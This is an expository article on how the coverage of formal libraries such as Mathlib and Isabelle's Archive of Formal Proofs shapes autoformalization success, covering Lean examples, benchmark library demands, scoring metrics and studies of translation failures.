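# How autoformalization success depends on formal library coverage

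## What a formal library supplies to a translation

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics, the mix of English and symbols in textbooks and papers, into a language that a proof assistant can check. The translator is usually a large language model. A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of each proof. The main ones include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle.

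Almost everyone who writes formal mathematics starts from a formal library rather than from bare logic. A formal library is a shared body of definitions and lemmas that the proof assistant has already checked. Lean's main library is Mathlib. Rothgang (2026) describes the routine in *Introduction to Mathlib*. A user imports the definitions and theorems the work needs, writes a statement, and then proves it with tactics, which are small programs that carry out proof steps. Lean checks the result, and the new theorem can then be added to the library and used in later proofs.

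Autoformalization covers two tasks. Statement autoformalization translates only what a theorem or definition claims, while proof autoformalization produces a formal proof, usually starting from an informal one. In Lean, a user can translate a statement without proving it by writing `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean will still check that the statement is well formed. The main difference between the tasks is how their results can be checked. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, regardless of who or what wrote it, but no program offers the same guarantee that the formal statement has the same meaning as the English one.

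### One theorem, from English to Lean

"A continuous function on [a, b] attains a maximum" is a sentence from a first course in analysis. In *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, Ma (2026) uses it in a lecture to show how many choices a short sentence can leave implicit. Here is one complete translation, with its proof. The comment after each double dash lists the library objects in that line.

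```lean
theorem attains_max {a b : ℝ} (hab : a ≤ b)          -- ℝ and its order
    {f : ℝ → ℝ}                                      -- ℝ
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :            -- ContinuousOn, Set.Icc
    ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, IsMaxOn f (Set.Icc a b) c :=  -- Set.Icc, IsMaxOn
  isCompact_Icc.exists_isMaxOn                       -- two lemmas
    (Set.nonempty_Icc.mpr hab) hf                    -- one lemma
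```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two real numbers, which Mathlib constructs because Lean has none on its own. The line also includes the assumption a ≤ b, labeled `hab`, which the English leaves out. Without it, a could be larger than b, so the interval would be empty and no point c could exist. The formal statement would then be false, but Lean would still accept it as well formed.

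In the second line, f is a function on the whole real line, although the English only needs it on [a, b]. Statements in Mathlib commonly define a function everywhere and restrict the assumptions instead, as the third line does. `ContinuousOn` means continuous on a given set, and `Set.Icc a b` is the closed interval from a to b. The letters `Icc` stand for "interval, closed, closed", while `Set.Ico` is closed on the left and open on the right. A translator who wrote `Continuous f` would also get a well-formed statement, but the theorem would be weaker because it would only cover functions that are continuous on the entire line.

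The fourth line is the claim. `IsMaxOn f s c` means that f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x in the set s. Ma writes the inequality out in full, which is equivalent.

The last two lines are the proof, which is short because Mathlib already contains the main theorem. Mathlib's documentation lists the extreme value theorem as `IsCompact.exists_isMaxOn`, which states that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains a maximum there. To apply it, the proof needs the closed interval to be compact, which is `isCompact_Icc`, and nonempty, which follows from a ≤ b by `Set.nonempty_Icc`.

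The library supplies definitions, lemmas, and the names and conventions for calling them. The definitions here are ℝ, `ContinuousOn`, `Set.Icc` and `IsMaxOn`. Without them, the translator would have to write them before it could state the theorem. The lemmas matter only for the proof. Without the three lemmas in Mathlib, the statement would be just as good, but its proof would have to establish from scratch that closed intervals are compact.

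A statement or proof depends on every library object it uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib 4*, an online technical report, counts 41% of Mathlib's dependency links as occurring only in proofs, 33% only in statements and 26% in both. The paper it re-examines gives 43.9%, 8.1% and 48.0%, respectively. The proof-only shares are roughly the same, but the statement-only shares differ widely because the newer count includes structural overhead in the signatures of definitions. A model that only translates statements can therefore ignore much of the library that a model writing proofs needs.

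Names and conventions cause a surprising amount of trouble. An identifier is the exact name of a library object, and Lean rejects a statement that contains an invented name, even one close to the real name. The right name may also not be where a mathematician would look. The extreme value theorem is filed under compactness, with no mention of intervals. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, so "V is a K-vector space" becomes `Module K V`, and the zero subspace is called "bot" because it is the bottom element of a lattice. Both examples are Rothgang's, and they follow from Mathlib's preference for general definitions. The same preference shapes the theorems. Mathlib states the topological part of Rolle's theorem for a function between two ordered spaces X and Y, with seven bracketed assumptions on them and no mention of real numbers.

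An object's correct name also doesn't show how to use it. In *DRIFT*, Zhang, Borchert and colleagues (2025) give the example of `ZMod`, the integers modulo n. Its definition shows that it takes a natural number and returns a type, but not that a variable of that type is written `a : ZMod p`. Zhang and colleagues count this gap between definition and usage among the main sources of malformed statements.

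A library's conventions can also leave a textbook result without an exact match. In calculus, if f is continuous on [a, b] and its derivative is zero on (a, b), then f is constant on [a, b]. Ma found no lemma of exactly this form in Mathlib. The closest, `constant_of_derivWithin_zero`, requires differentiability on the whole closed interval and uses `derivWithin`, a derivative relative to a set, because the ordinary derivative depends on values on both sides of an endpoint. A translator can state the textbook version but can't apply this lemma to it directly.

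### One sign, several integrals

Translation involves much more than looking up the right word, as the integral sign shows.

A textbook's ∫ f(x) dx from a to b could stand for several objects in Mathlib. `MeasureTheory.integral` is the Bochner integral, which extends the Lebesgue integral to vector-valued functions. `intervalIntegral` is built on it and keeps track of direction, so swapping a and b flips the sign. The Riemann integral of first-year calculus is in a separate module, `BoxIntegral`, where a parameter selects among the Riemann, Henstock–Kurzweil and McShane integrals. Mathlib has no definition of the "indefinite integral". Ma lists the alternatives a translator has to choose from: the claim that F has derivative f everywhere, the set of all such F, or the function that sends x to the integral from a to x.

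The choice between the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals barely matters for a continuous function on a bounded interval, since the two agree. It does matter for Ma's running example, the integral of sin(x)/x from 1 to infinity. The integral from 1 to R converges to about 0.625 as R grows, because the positive and negative parts of the curve largely cancel. This limit is the improper Riemann integral. The Lebesgue integral exists only if the total area between the curve and the axis is finite when all of it counts as positive, and here that area is infinite. So "The integral of sin(x)/x from 1 to infinity exists" is true if the translator writes it as a limit of interval integrals, but false if the translator uses `IntegrableOn`, Mathlib's predicate for Lebesgue integrability on a set.

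The problem is worse if the translator writes down the integral over the half-line without asking whether it exists. Mathlib's integral must return a value for every function, and as Rothgang notes, it returns 0 when the function is not integrable. The expression is therefore well formed, but its value is 0 where the textbook has 0.625.

The translator has to work out which integral the author meant, a mathematical judgement that even perfect knowledge of Lean's syntax would not settle. That choice also determines which lemmas are easy to use. Ma's two named forms of the fundamental theorem of calculus both concern `intervalIntegral`, so a translator who chose `BoxIntegral` to match the textbook would need a bridging theorem, with its own hypotheses, before using them.

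### How big the libraries are, and how material gets in

In August 2026, Rothgang reported that Mathlib had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, with many of the definitions generated automatically. Mathlib is a single library by design, because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other, and so the parts have to be compatible.

Isabelle's counterpart is the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection organized like a journal. According to the Archive's *Statistics* page, the release for Isabelle's January 2026 version has 1,024 entries by 607 authors, with about 325,400 lemmas. The development version, which will become the next release, has 1,042 entries, about 330,300 lemmas and 5.52 million lines. These totals exclude the library that ships with Isabelle, which contains the basic material. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a 2025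 talk, Eberl, an editor of the Archive, puts that library at roughly 900,000 lines and gives the example that basic complex analysis ships with Isabelle while the Riemann zeta function goes in the Archive.

Eberl put the Archive at two to three times the size of Mathlib, with Lean catching up fast, but called such comparisons of lemma counts apples and oranges. Most Archive entries are not used by any other entry, and the most popular one, on list indices, is used by 26. Eberl also describes general facts about multivariate polynomials that are scattered over half a dozen entries on other subjects. A lemma scattered in this way helps a translator less than the count suggests.

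The difference comes from how each library accepts material. A Mathlib contributor proposes a change on GitHub, where automatic tests run on it. Anyone may review it, a group of 32 experienced reviewers can recommend it, and one of 28 maintainers must accept it. Contributors must follow a strict naming convention and disclose any use of AI. The Archive of Formal Proofs takes larger pieces and reviews them less strictly. Its *Entry Submission* rules forbid `sorry` and some brittle proof styles, and authors must agree to maintain their entry or nominate someone who will. An editor reads each submission, typically over days or weeks. According to Eberl, the standard for acceptance is generally low, and nobody guarantees that the author chose the best approach.

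Neither size measures how much of mathematics the libraries cover. In a February discussion thread, *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, Commelin (2026) questioned the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's estimate that about a thousand more definitions would be enough for the papers in a leading journal. Mathlib had 124,201 definitions at the time, so the estimate implies that it already had 99% of those needed. Commelin's own figure, presented as a gut feeling, was about 10% or even less. Such a large disagreement between two people who know the subject suggests that nobody has a good measurement.

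### How researchers score a translation

The type-check rate is the share of outputs that the proof assistant accepts as well formed. A statement type-checks if its syntax is right, each operation gets the kind of argument it takes, and every name exists in the library. The property people want is faithfulness, which means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the informal one.

A tiny example shows the gap. Translate "f has derivative 0 at 0" as

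```lean
deriv f 0 = 0
```

The equation `deriv f 0 = 0` type-checks as a translation of "f has derivative 0 at 0". But Mathlib's `deriv` returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so the equation also holds for a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 0. The faithful translation is `HasDerivAt f 0 0`, which states that the derivative exists and equals 0.

People make such mistakes too. In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) translated exercises from a graduate algebra textbook, and one of their handwritten statements about the inverse of a product type-checked even though it had the inverses in the wrong order. They also measured how much type-checking and faithfulness can differ. GPT-5, with one attempt per exercise, produced something that type-checked for 44.1% of 1,966 exercises. Codex, a coding agent built on the same model, could retry using Lean's error messages and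 reached 95.5%. A second language model, judging the files for meaning whether or not they type-checked, rated 45.1% of GPT-5's and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. Lee and colleagues warn that the two systems aren't directly comparable and that the judge's scores are only a relative signal. Still, Codex's type-check rate was more than double GPT-5's, while its faithfulness rate was about six percentage points higher.

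Human experts are the best judges of faithfulness, but they are slow. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, presents an automatic substitute called BEq+. It compares the model's statement with an expert-written reference, using a fixed list of Lean tactics to try to derive each statement from the other. The model's statement counts as correct only if both attempts succeed. The original BEq, from *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to search for the derivations.

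The tactics have to be deliberately weak because any two true theorems logically imply each other. A prover strong enough to prove the reference outright would count it as equivalent to every other theorem in the library. BEq+ therefore lets its search tactic use the candidate statement but no other theorems. This makes it miss many correct statements, so a BEq+ score is best read as a low estimate. On 3,752 labelled pairs, 98.0% of the statements that BEq+ accepted were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones. When Poiroux and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the exercises in a corrected version of ProofNet, an undergraduate benchmark, human readers judged 45.1% of the results correct, while BEq+ accepted 23.4%.

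BEq+ is much better than type-check rates for ranking systems. Across 65 combinations of model and method, BEq+ scores had a correlation of 0.974 with human judgement, compared with 0.655 for type-check rates. This assumes that the references are correct, but Poiroux and colleagues found and corrected mistakes in 31.8% of the published Lean 4 references for ProofNet.

The last measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It can make a weak translator look strong. In the same paper, a small open model's BEq+ score rose from 4.11% with one attempt to 40.54% with a thousand. For proofs, pass@k fairly describes what a user would get, because Lean can identify the attempt that works. For statements, it counts a problem as solved if any of the k translations is correct, but a user without the reference has no such check and would still have to find the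 correct one.

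## How much library the standard benchmarks need

Researchers usually test provers and translators on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that people have formalized by hand. Three of the best known are miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench. They require very different amounts of library, so the same score can mean different things on each.

| | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
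| First published | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Problems | 488 | 371 | 640 (now 672 in Lean) |
| Main sources | School competitions and exercises | Undergraduate textbooks | Putnam Competition |
| Proof assistants at release | Lean, Metamath; parts in Isabelle and HOL Light | Lean | Lean, Isabelle, Rocq |
| Average Mathlib objects per statement | 0.43 (test half) | 3.39 | No matching count |

### From school algebra to Sylow subgroups

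miniF2F is the least demanding. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, took its problems from the AMC and AIME, two American high-school competitions, from the International Mathematical Olympiad, from an exercise collection called MATH, and from school and university courses. They split the problems into a test half and a validation half of 244 each. They describe the benchmark as Olympiad-level, but only 20 problems in each half come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while 130 are algebra and number theory exercises from MATH. One of the AMC problems looks like this in Lean:

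```lean
theorem amc12_2000_p11 (a b : ℝ) (h₀ : a ≠ 0 ∧ b ≠ 0)
    (h₁ : a * b = a - b) :
    a / b + b / a - a * b = 2 := sorry
```

Many miniF2F problems can be translated with only the real numbers and arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 0.43 Mathlib objects per test statement across 224 statements, after removing 20 that were duplicates or failed to compile. Each statement uses a whole number of objects, so at least 57% must use none. The count probably leaves out basics such as ℝ, which many of the problems need.

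ProofNet needs a real library. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, formalized textbook exercises in analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology. Zhang and colleagues' average of 3.39 objects comes from a later version with 374 theorems. One exercise is about a group with 312 elements and asks for a proof that, for at least one prime factor p of 312, the group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose elements all have orders that are powers of p.) The original reference, in the older Lean 3 syntax, introduces a finite group G with 312 elements and then claims

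```lean
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : sylow p G), P.normal
```

The statement relies on Mathlib for groups, finiteness, cardinality, Sylow subgroups and normality. It is also wrong, because it doesn't require p to be prime and Mathlib defines `sylow p G` for every natural number p. When p = 312, the whole group counts as a "Sylow 312-subgroup" of itself, since every element of G raised to the power 312 gives the identity. A group is always normal in itself, so the exercise becomes trivial. Even a person who finds all the right library objects can miss a convention attached to one of them, and Poiroux and colleagues' corrections to nearly a third of ProofNet's Lean 4 references suggest that such mistakes are common.

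The average of 3.39 is also much smaller than the number of library entries a statement depends on, because it includes only the objects the statement uses and not the many others those objects depend on. Azerbayev and colleagues give the example of perfectoid spaces, a research-level notion in geometry, whose Lean definition depends on more than 3,000 theorems and definitions. The average also leaves out anything needed only for the proof, such as Sylow's theorems in the exercise above.

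*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) takes its 640 problems from the main mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. It tags 253 as algebra, 226 as analysis, 107 as number theory and only 28 as abstract algebra, with some problems in several categories. The problems vary a lot in how much library they need. A 1988 problem about writing integers as xy + xz + yz + 1 uses only whole numbers and arithmetic. A 2008 problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions that send each rational number to a rational with the same denominator, and its Lean version uses Mathlib's `ContDiff` to express differentiability.

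Zhang and colleagues did not run their experiments on PutnamBench, so there is no PutnamBench figure to compare with 0.43 and 3.39. The time people took to formalize each statement, about 15 minutes for miniF2F and about 25 for PutnamBench, gives a rough idea of how much library the benchmark needs. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the difference largely to PutnamBench's more complex problems, which often use definitions that the team had to look up in each library.

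### The same problems in different proof assistants

PutnamBench is a useful test of library differences because one team tried to formalize the same problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 2024 the team had formalized all 640 problems in Lean and Isabelle but only 417 in Rocq. The project's website, University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench*, now lists 672 for Lean, 640 for Isabelle and 412 for Rocq.

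Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with Rocq to its libraries. Rocq has no single broad library comparable to Mathlib or Isabelle's, so they had to work with separate repositories. But the missing third doesn't reflect library coverage alone. The team worked on Rocq last, after Lean and Isabelle, and the languages themselves differ. Isabelle, for instance, has no subtyping, which the team used heavily in Lean, so even a complete library would not have let them copy statements across. Lean's lead of 32 over Isabelle appeared after the 2024 paper, which attributes no such difference to a library gap.

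The ranking reverses in geometry. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that Lean's library covered too little geometry to express most Euclidean problems, while Rocq had GeoCoq, an extensive geometry repository. A library can be ahead in most subjects and behind in one, and an overall count of definitions or lemmas would not show this.

The versions of miniF2F are weaker evidence about libraries. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues had finished the Lean and Metamath versions and called the Isabelle and HOL Light versions work in progress, but they didn't blame the libraries. By 2024 Tsoukalas and colleagues described all 488 problems as formalized in all four systems. Zheng and colleagues do point to weak libraries in explaining their choice of topics. They wanted problems that most systems could express, so they favored algebra, number theory and inequalities over geometry and combinatorics.

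Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of model, GPT-f, for Lean and for Metamath, with comparable amounts of computing. With one attempt per problem, it proved 24.6% of the test half of the benchmark in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath. They think the main reason is Lean's tactics. To prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2, the Lean model called a tactic for nonlinear inequalities and supplied three facts about squares. Metamath has no tactics, so its proofs must spell out each rewriting step. If they are right, most of the gap comes from automation rather than library coverage, and adding more definitions and lemmas to Metamath's library would not close it.

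### Problems that never enter a benchmark

Before a problem can enter a benchmark of this kind, somebody has to write a reference statement for it. If the library lacks the necessary definitions, benchmark builders usually pick another problem. Azerbayev and colleagues made it a policy to exclude problems that depend on "relatively less mature" parts of Mathlib, such as Euclidean geometry and combinatorics. In MathAdv, another benchmark, 23 of the 321 problems were left unformalized because Mathlib lacked the necessary support.

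The effect on scores is simple to write down. Suppose that a library can express a share c of the theorems in some field. A translator gets a share s of those theorems right, and a share u of the others. Its success rate on the whole field is

cs + (1 − c)u

but a benchmark drawn only from the expressible theorems measures s. If c is 0.5, s is 0.9 and u is 0, the benchmark score is 90% and the rate for the field is 45%. Nothing in the benchmark would reveal the difference. For research mathematics nobody has a good value for c, as the disagreement between Commelin and Buzzard shows.

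For Putnam problems in Lean, c is probably high. The competition sets 12 problems a year, and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) dates the benchmark's problems to between 1962 and 2023. That period produced about 744 problems, and the benchmark has 672 of them in Lean, or 90%. Library gaps can therefore explain at most about 10% of the problems being left out, and some of those may be missing for other reasons.

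A problem's inclusion in the benchmark doesn't prove that the library covers its subject, though. A 1986 Putnam problem places a rectangle of base b and height h in a circle of radius 1, adds an isosceles triangle in the region that one base cuts off, and asks when the two shapes have the same area. The Isabelle version assumes that b and h are positive, that b² + h² = 2² and that bh = 0.5b(1 − h/2), and concludes that h = 2/5. It doesn't mention the circle, rectangle or triangle. Whoever wrote the statement did the geometry by hand, so Isabelle only had to supply real arithmetic. A translator starting from the English would have to do the same geometry or find the shapes in a library.

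Benchmark makers also filter out some problems in ways that make translation look easier than it is. Zheng and colleagues discarded word problems when formalizing them was most of the difficulty. That makes sense for a test of provers, but it removes the problems that would test a translator. Azerbayev and colleagues avoided theorems that were already in Mathlib or likely to enter it, so that models could not have memorized them. In practice, they left out abstract, theory-building results and kept applications of general results to specific cases. As a result, Mathlib usually contains the definitions a ProofNet exercise needs but not the result itself.

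Newer benchmarks have loosened the restriction but not dropped it. Lean's benchmark of hard problems, lean-eval, accepts problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, plus perhaps a page of extra setup. *AutoformBench* (2026) goes further and makes building missing Mathlib infrastructure part of the task.

### Scores in late 2026

Provers can now solve nearly all of miniF2F. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the top result as 243 of the 244 test problems (99.6%), by ByteDance's Seed-Prover. PutnamBench stayed difficult only a little longer. In 2024, the best method that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried in Lean proved one of 640 problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's prover had solved all 672 by August 2026. Aleph also found 28 formal statements that did not match the English, and the benchmark's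 maintainers accepted every correction.

The effect of library coverage is harder to judge on ProofNet. Wizwand's *theorem proving*, a page that collects published results, lists LongCat-Flash-Prover at the top with 47.3% at pass@32, though newer systems may have passed it. ProofNet's heavier use of the library may explain the low score. The same model got 46.7% on a set of Olympiad problems, and most textbook exercises ought to need less ingenuity than those, so something other than the ingenuity required may be lowering its ProofNet score. But the score alone can't separate the effect of library use from that of faulty reference statements, which could explain part of the shortfall because no prover can prove a false statement.

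A near-perfect score on miniF2F is weak evidence about library use because the benchmark's statements involve so little of Mathlib. It doesn't predict success on PutnamBench either. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that its model scores 93.03% on the miniF2F test half but solves only 93 PutnamBench problems, or about 14%. This drop doesn't measure library dependence, since PutnamBench problems are harder as well as broader.

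*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026, when Aleph had solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. Unless Mathlib changed greatly between those runs, the extra 168 proofs came from more searching, not a larger library. So Mathlib already contained enough to build on for these problems, and the $100 limit was too low to solve them.

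In its complete run, Aleph wrote proofs that averaged 924 lines and about 18 lemmas or theorems each, for a total of 12,119 lemmas and theorems across the benchmark. Some of these must be steps that only make sense inside one problem. Others may be general facts that Mathlib lacks, or that it has under names Aleph didn't find. Logical Intelligence does not break down the total, so the perfect score doesn't show how much a better library would have saved. The average cost was $74 per problem, which leaves some room for savings.

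The lean-eval results show that proving a theorem can require much more of the library than stating it. Axiom Prover leads Lean's leaderboard with 264 solved problems. The theorems under its entry include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction. The formal claim is a single line, `dimH K = 3`, which uses Mathlib's Hausdorff dimension and one definition that the benchmark adds. The known proof is long and comes from recent research. Even when a benchmark selects problems by their definitions, the proofs can require many lemmas that the library doesn't have, which provers can now sometimes supply.

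None of these proving scores measures translation, because the prover starts from a formal statement that a person wrote. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested the whole route from English to a finished proof. They found mismatches between the English and formal statements in more than half of miniF2F's problems. The best combination of translator and prover reached 40% on the original benchmark and 70% after they corrected both sets of statements. Missing definitions can account for very little of the remaining 30%, because miniF2F needs so little library coverage. Translators have improved since then.

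## How failures divide between library and reasoning

A translation can fail because it needs something the library lacks, because the translator doesn't know what the library contains, or because the translator gets the mathematics wrong. Several research groups have read failed outputs and sorted them by cause. In their counts, library errors outnumber reasoning errors only if "library error" includes many mistakes that a larger library would not fix.

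### An early count

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, had Codex translate school problems from the MATH collection into Isabelle. (This Codex was an early OpenAI model for writing code, not the coding agent that now has the same name.) They checked 150 translations by hand, 50 from each of three subjects, and judged 38 of them perfect. They gave the other 112 these labels:

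| Label | Algebra | Number theory | Intermediate algebra | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to align definitions or concepts | 10 | 18 | 18 | 46 |
| Wrong application of functions | 6 | 13 | 16 | 35 |
| Incomplete, ill-formed or unclear prompt | 9 | 3 | 14 | 26 |
| Inconsistent or missing assumption | 8 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| Syntax or type error | 7 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Definition missing from Isabelle | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
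| Other | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The labels add up to 177, so many of the failed translations must have more than one.

The share of failures due to the library depends on what counts as a library error. Counting only failures labelled as missing an Isabelle definition, the share is 15 of 112 (13%). A wider count also includes failing to match a concept to the library's version of it and using a library function wrongly. The table doesn't show which translations share labels, so the three labels together could cover anywhere from 46 failures (41%) to 86 (77%), depending on how much they overlap.

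Most of the uncertainty comes from mistakes involving concepts that Isabelle already had. Codex often failed to translate "the greatest possible value" into Isabelle's `Greatest` or `Max`, and it didn't write a factorial as `fact n`. Adding definitions would not have fixed either mistake. Codex was trained on very little Isabelle, since the entire Archive of Formal Proofs was then about 180 MB, at most 0.18% of the model's training data.

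The 15 missing definitions are probably fewer than a similar sample from mathematics in general would show. Wu and colleagues chose competition problems partly because Isabelle's libraries already had most of the background those problems need.

One case study by Wu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. In the problem, f is a linear function with f(6) − f(2) = 12, and the task is to find f(12) − f(2). Codex wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle had a ready-made term for the school concept, and Wu and colleagues describe the name as made up. When they added an example to the prompt that explained what a line is, Codex translated the problem perfectly, with the library unchanged. A reader could attribute the first failure to a missing definition, an invented name, or Codex not taking the very easy mathematical step of working out that "linear" here means f(x) = ax + b.

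### Real definitions and the import line

School problems involve few concepts, so Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025) collected harder definitions for *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*. They took 56 from Wikipedia's machine-learning pages (Def_Wiki) and 30 from seven papers at ICML, a machine-learning conference (Def_ArXiv). They chose machine learning because its concepts are less likely to have formal versions that a model could have memorized. One entry defines Rademacher complexity, which combines an expectation, a supremum and a sum over random signs.

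Three language models translated the definitions into Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle. The researchers grouped Isabelle's error messages into syntax errors, undefined items and type mismatches, and counted timeouts and invalid imports separately. Isabelle accepted GPT-4o's translations of only 5 of the 46 Def_Wiki test definitions. Half of GPT-4o's outputs contained an undefined item.

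That looks like a gap in the library, but it mostly wasn't. An Isabelle file starts with a list of the theory files it imports. In several of the published examples, GPT-4o imported only `Main`, which doesn't include the real numbers, and then used real numbers anyway. It also sometimes imported files that don't exist. For each definition, Zhang and colleagues picked out the relevant library material by hand and corrected the imports, leaving the rest of the code alone. In a further experiment they also put the library's own definitions into GPT-4o's prompt. The results on Def_Wiki were:

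| | Original imports | Corrected imports | Corrected imports and definitions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Isabelle | 10.9% | 34.8% | 19.6% |
| Undefined item | 50.0% | 17.4% | 30.4% |
| Syntax error | 19.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| Type mismatch | 13.0% | 23.9% | 26.1% |

Correcting the imports removed about two thirds of the undefined-item errors without adding anything to Isabelle's library. On the miniF2F test problems, importing the files for real and complex numbers raised acceptance from 25.4% to 67.2%.

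Much of this failure is specific to Isabelle. Zhang and colleagues considered a header that imports the whole library, but objected that a human expert wouldn't work that way. In Lean, however, many files start with the single line `import Mathlib`, and a model that writes this line can't fail by leaving out the import for the real numbers.

Syntax errors and type mismatches became more common after the correction, probably because the import errors had been hiding them. Error counts for code that doesn't run generally have this problem, because they reflect whichever error stopped the checker first, and fixing that error may only reveal the next one.

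In the last column, the number of GPT-4o's definitions that were accepted unexpectedly fell from 16 to 9 when the model was given the relevant definitions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can't make good use of formal definitions in the prompt. However, the prompt that supplied the definitions also told GPT-4o to assume that it could use nothing from the library beyond `Main`, so the experiment changed two things at once. For that reason, and because GPT-4o is now an old model, the result is weak evidence against supplying definitions.

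These are type-check rates, which don't measure faithfulness, so a reasoning error that still type-checks counts as a success. GPT-4o's translation of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that one item beats another, passed once it had the right import. But the code contains no reference to probability and omits the condition that the scores are positive.

### Correct proofs that fail in Lean

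A fairer test would grade the mathematics and the formal code separately, as *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) did with algebra problems at three levels. FATE-M has 150 undergraduate textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honors and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, given two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems.

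In this benchmark, a model receives a finished Lean statement and has to prove it. Most models first wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translated it into Lean, so a single attempt included both reasoning and translation. Experts graded one informal proof per problem, whereas each model had 64 attempts at the Lean proofs.

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, wrote correct informal proofs for 71% of FATE-H and proved none of it in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which specializes in Lean, got 39% right informally and 3% in Lean. No model proved anything from FATE-X in Lean. The true gap is larger, because the models had one attempt at each informal proof and 64 at each Lean proof.

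Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is translation into Lean. This is clearly right for DeepSeek-R1 on FATE-H but not on FATE-X, where only 33% of its informal proofs were correct. A perfect translator would have raised its FATE-X score from 0 to 33%, and the other 67% would still have failed because the mathematics was wrong. For the three specialized provers, at least 91% would still have failed.

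The two abilities also interfere with each other. When DeepSeek-R1 saw only the English problem and only had to write an ordinary proof, it got 43% of FATE-X right. Having to produce Lean lowered its mathematical accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the formal task can contribute to failures in the informal part of an attempt.

The experts then looked at the FATE-H attempts in which the informal proof was correct but the Lean proof failed. They sorted the errors into four categories:

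- Mathlib hallucinations: using theorems or definitions that don't exist, guessing the wrong name for one that does, or misremembering what it takes or concludes.
- Lean proficiency issues: misunderstanding Lean's syntax, its types or what a tactic will do.
- General capability issues: changing the file's header against instructions, repeating steps, leaving gaps or mismatching brackets.
- Misalignment: writing a Lean proof that doesn't follow the informal one.

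| Attempts with the error | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (of 39) | DeepSeek-R1 (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib hallucination | 35 | 70 |
| Lean proficiency | 36 | 70 |
| General capability (header) | Not counted | 63 |
| General capability (other) | 19 | 18 |
| Misalignment | 3 | 0 |

Errors about Mathlib appear in 90% of the first model's attempts and 99% of the second's. These rates don't prove that the library is the problem.

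The experts had already set aside every attempt with faulty mathematics, which removed most of the reasoning errors. The table therefore can't show that library errors outnumber reasoning errors.

Nearly every attempt had several kinds of error. Correcting every Mathlib hallucination and nothing else could have rescued at most 3 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39 attempts and 1 of DeepSeek-R1's 71, because the rest had Lean proficiency errors. Correcting only the Lean proficiency errors would have helped about as little. Jiang and colleagues suggest searching Mathlib for relevant theorems, with their exact types. That would probably help, but these models would also have needed to write better Lean.

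The hallucination category also combines theorems that Mathlib lacks with theorems that it has under another name. Only the missing theorems are gaps in coverage, and there is no separate count of them.

### FATE scores since then

The original FATE scores are badly out of date. In February 2026, *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reported 98% on FATE-M, 66% on FATE-H and 24% on FATE-X. In the same month, *M2F* reported solving 96 of the 100 FATE-H problems automatically and one more with light expert help. Of the other three, two stayed unsolved and one had a wrong formal statement.

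The highest FATE-X score, from October, is 90 of the 100 problems proved, with one run on each. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, achieved it by putting GPT-5.6 Sol in a simple loop that returns Lean's error messages and lets the model search Mathlib.

Thirty-eight of the FATE-X problems use definitions that Mathlib didn't have when the team wrote the benchmark. The problem files supply the definitions, but a prover may have to work out the basic lemmas about them, which DeepSeek-R1 rarely tried to do in 2025. Even if all ten of the loop's failures were among these 38 problems, it proved the other 28.

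Better models account for some of the improvement. In the same loop, with the same tools for searching Mathlib, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 81 problems at $113 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 at $38. The gap therefore comes from the models, but the comparison doesn't separate library knowledge from reasoning, since a newer model may both recall more of Mathlib and reason better.

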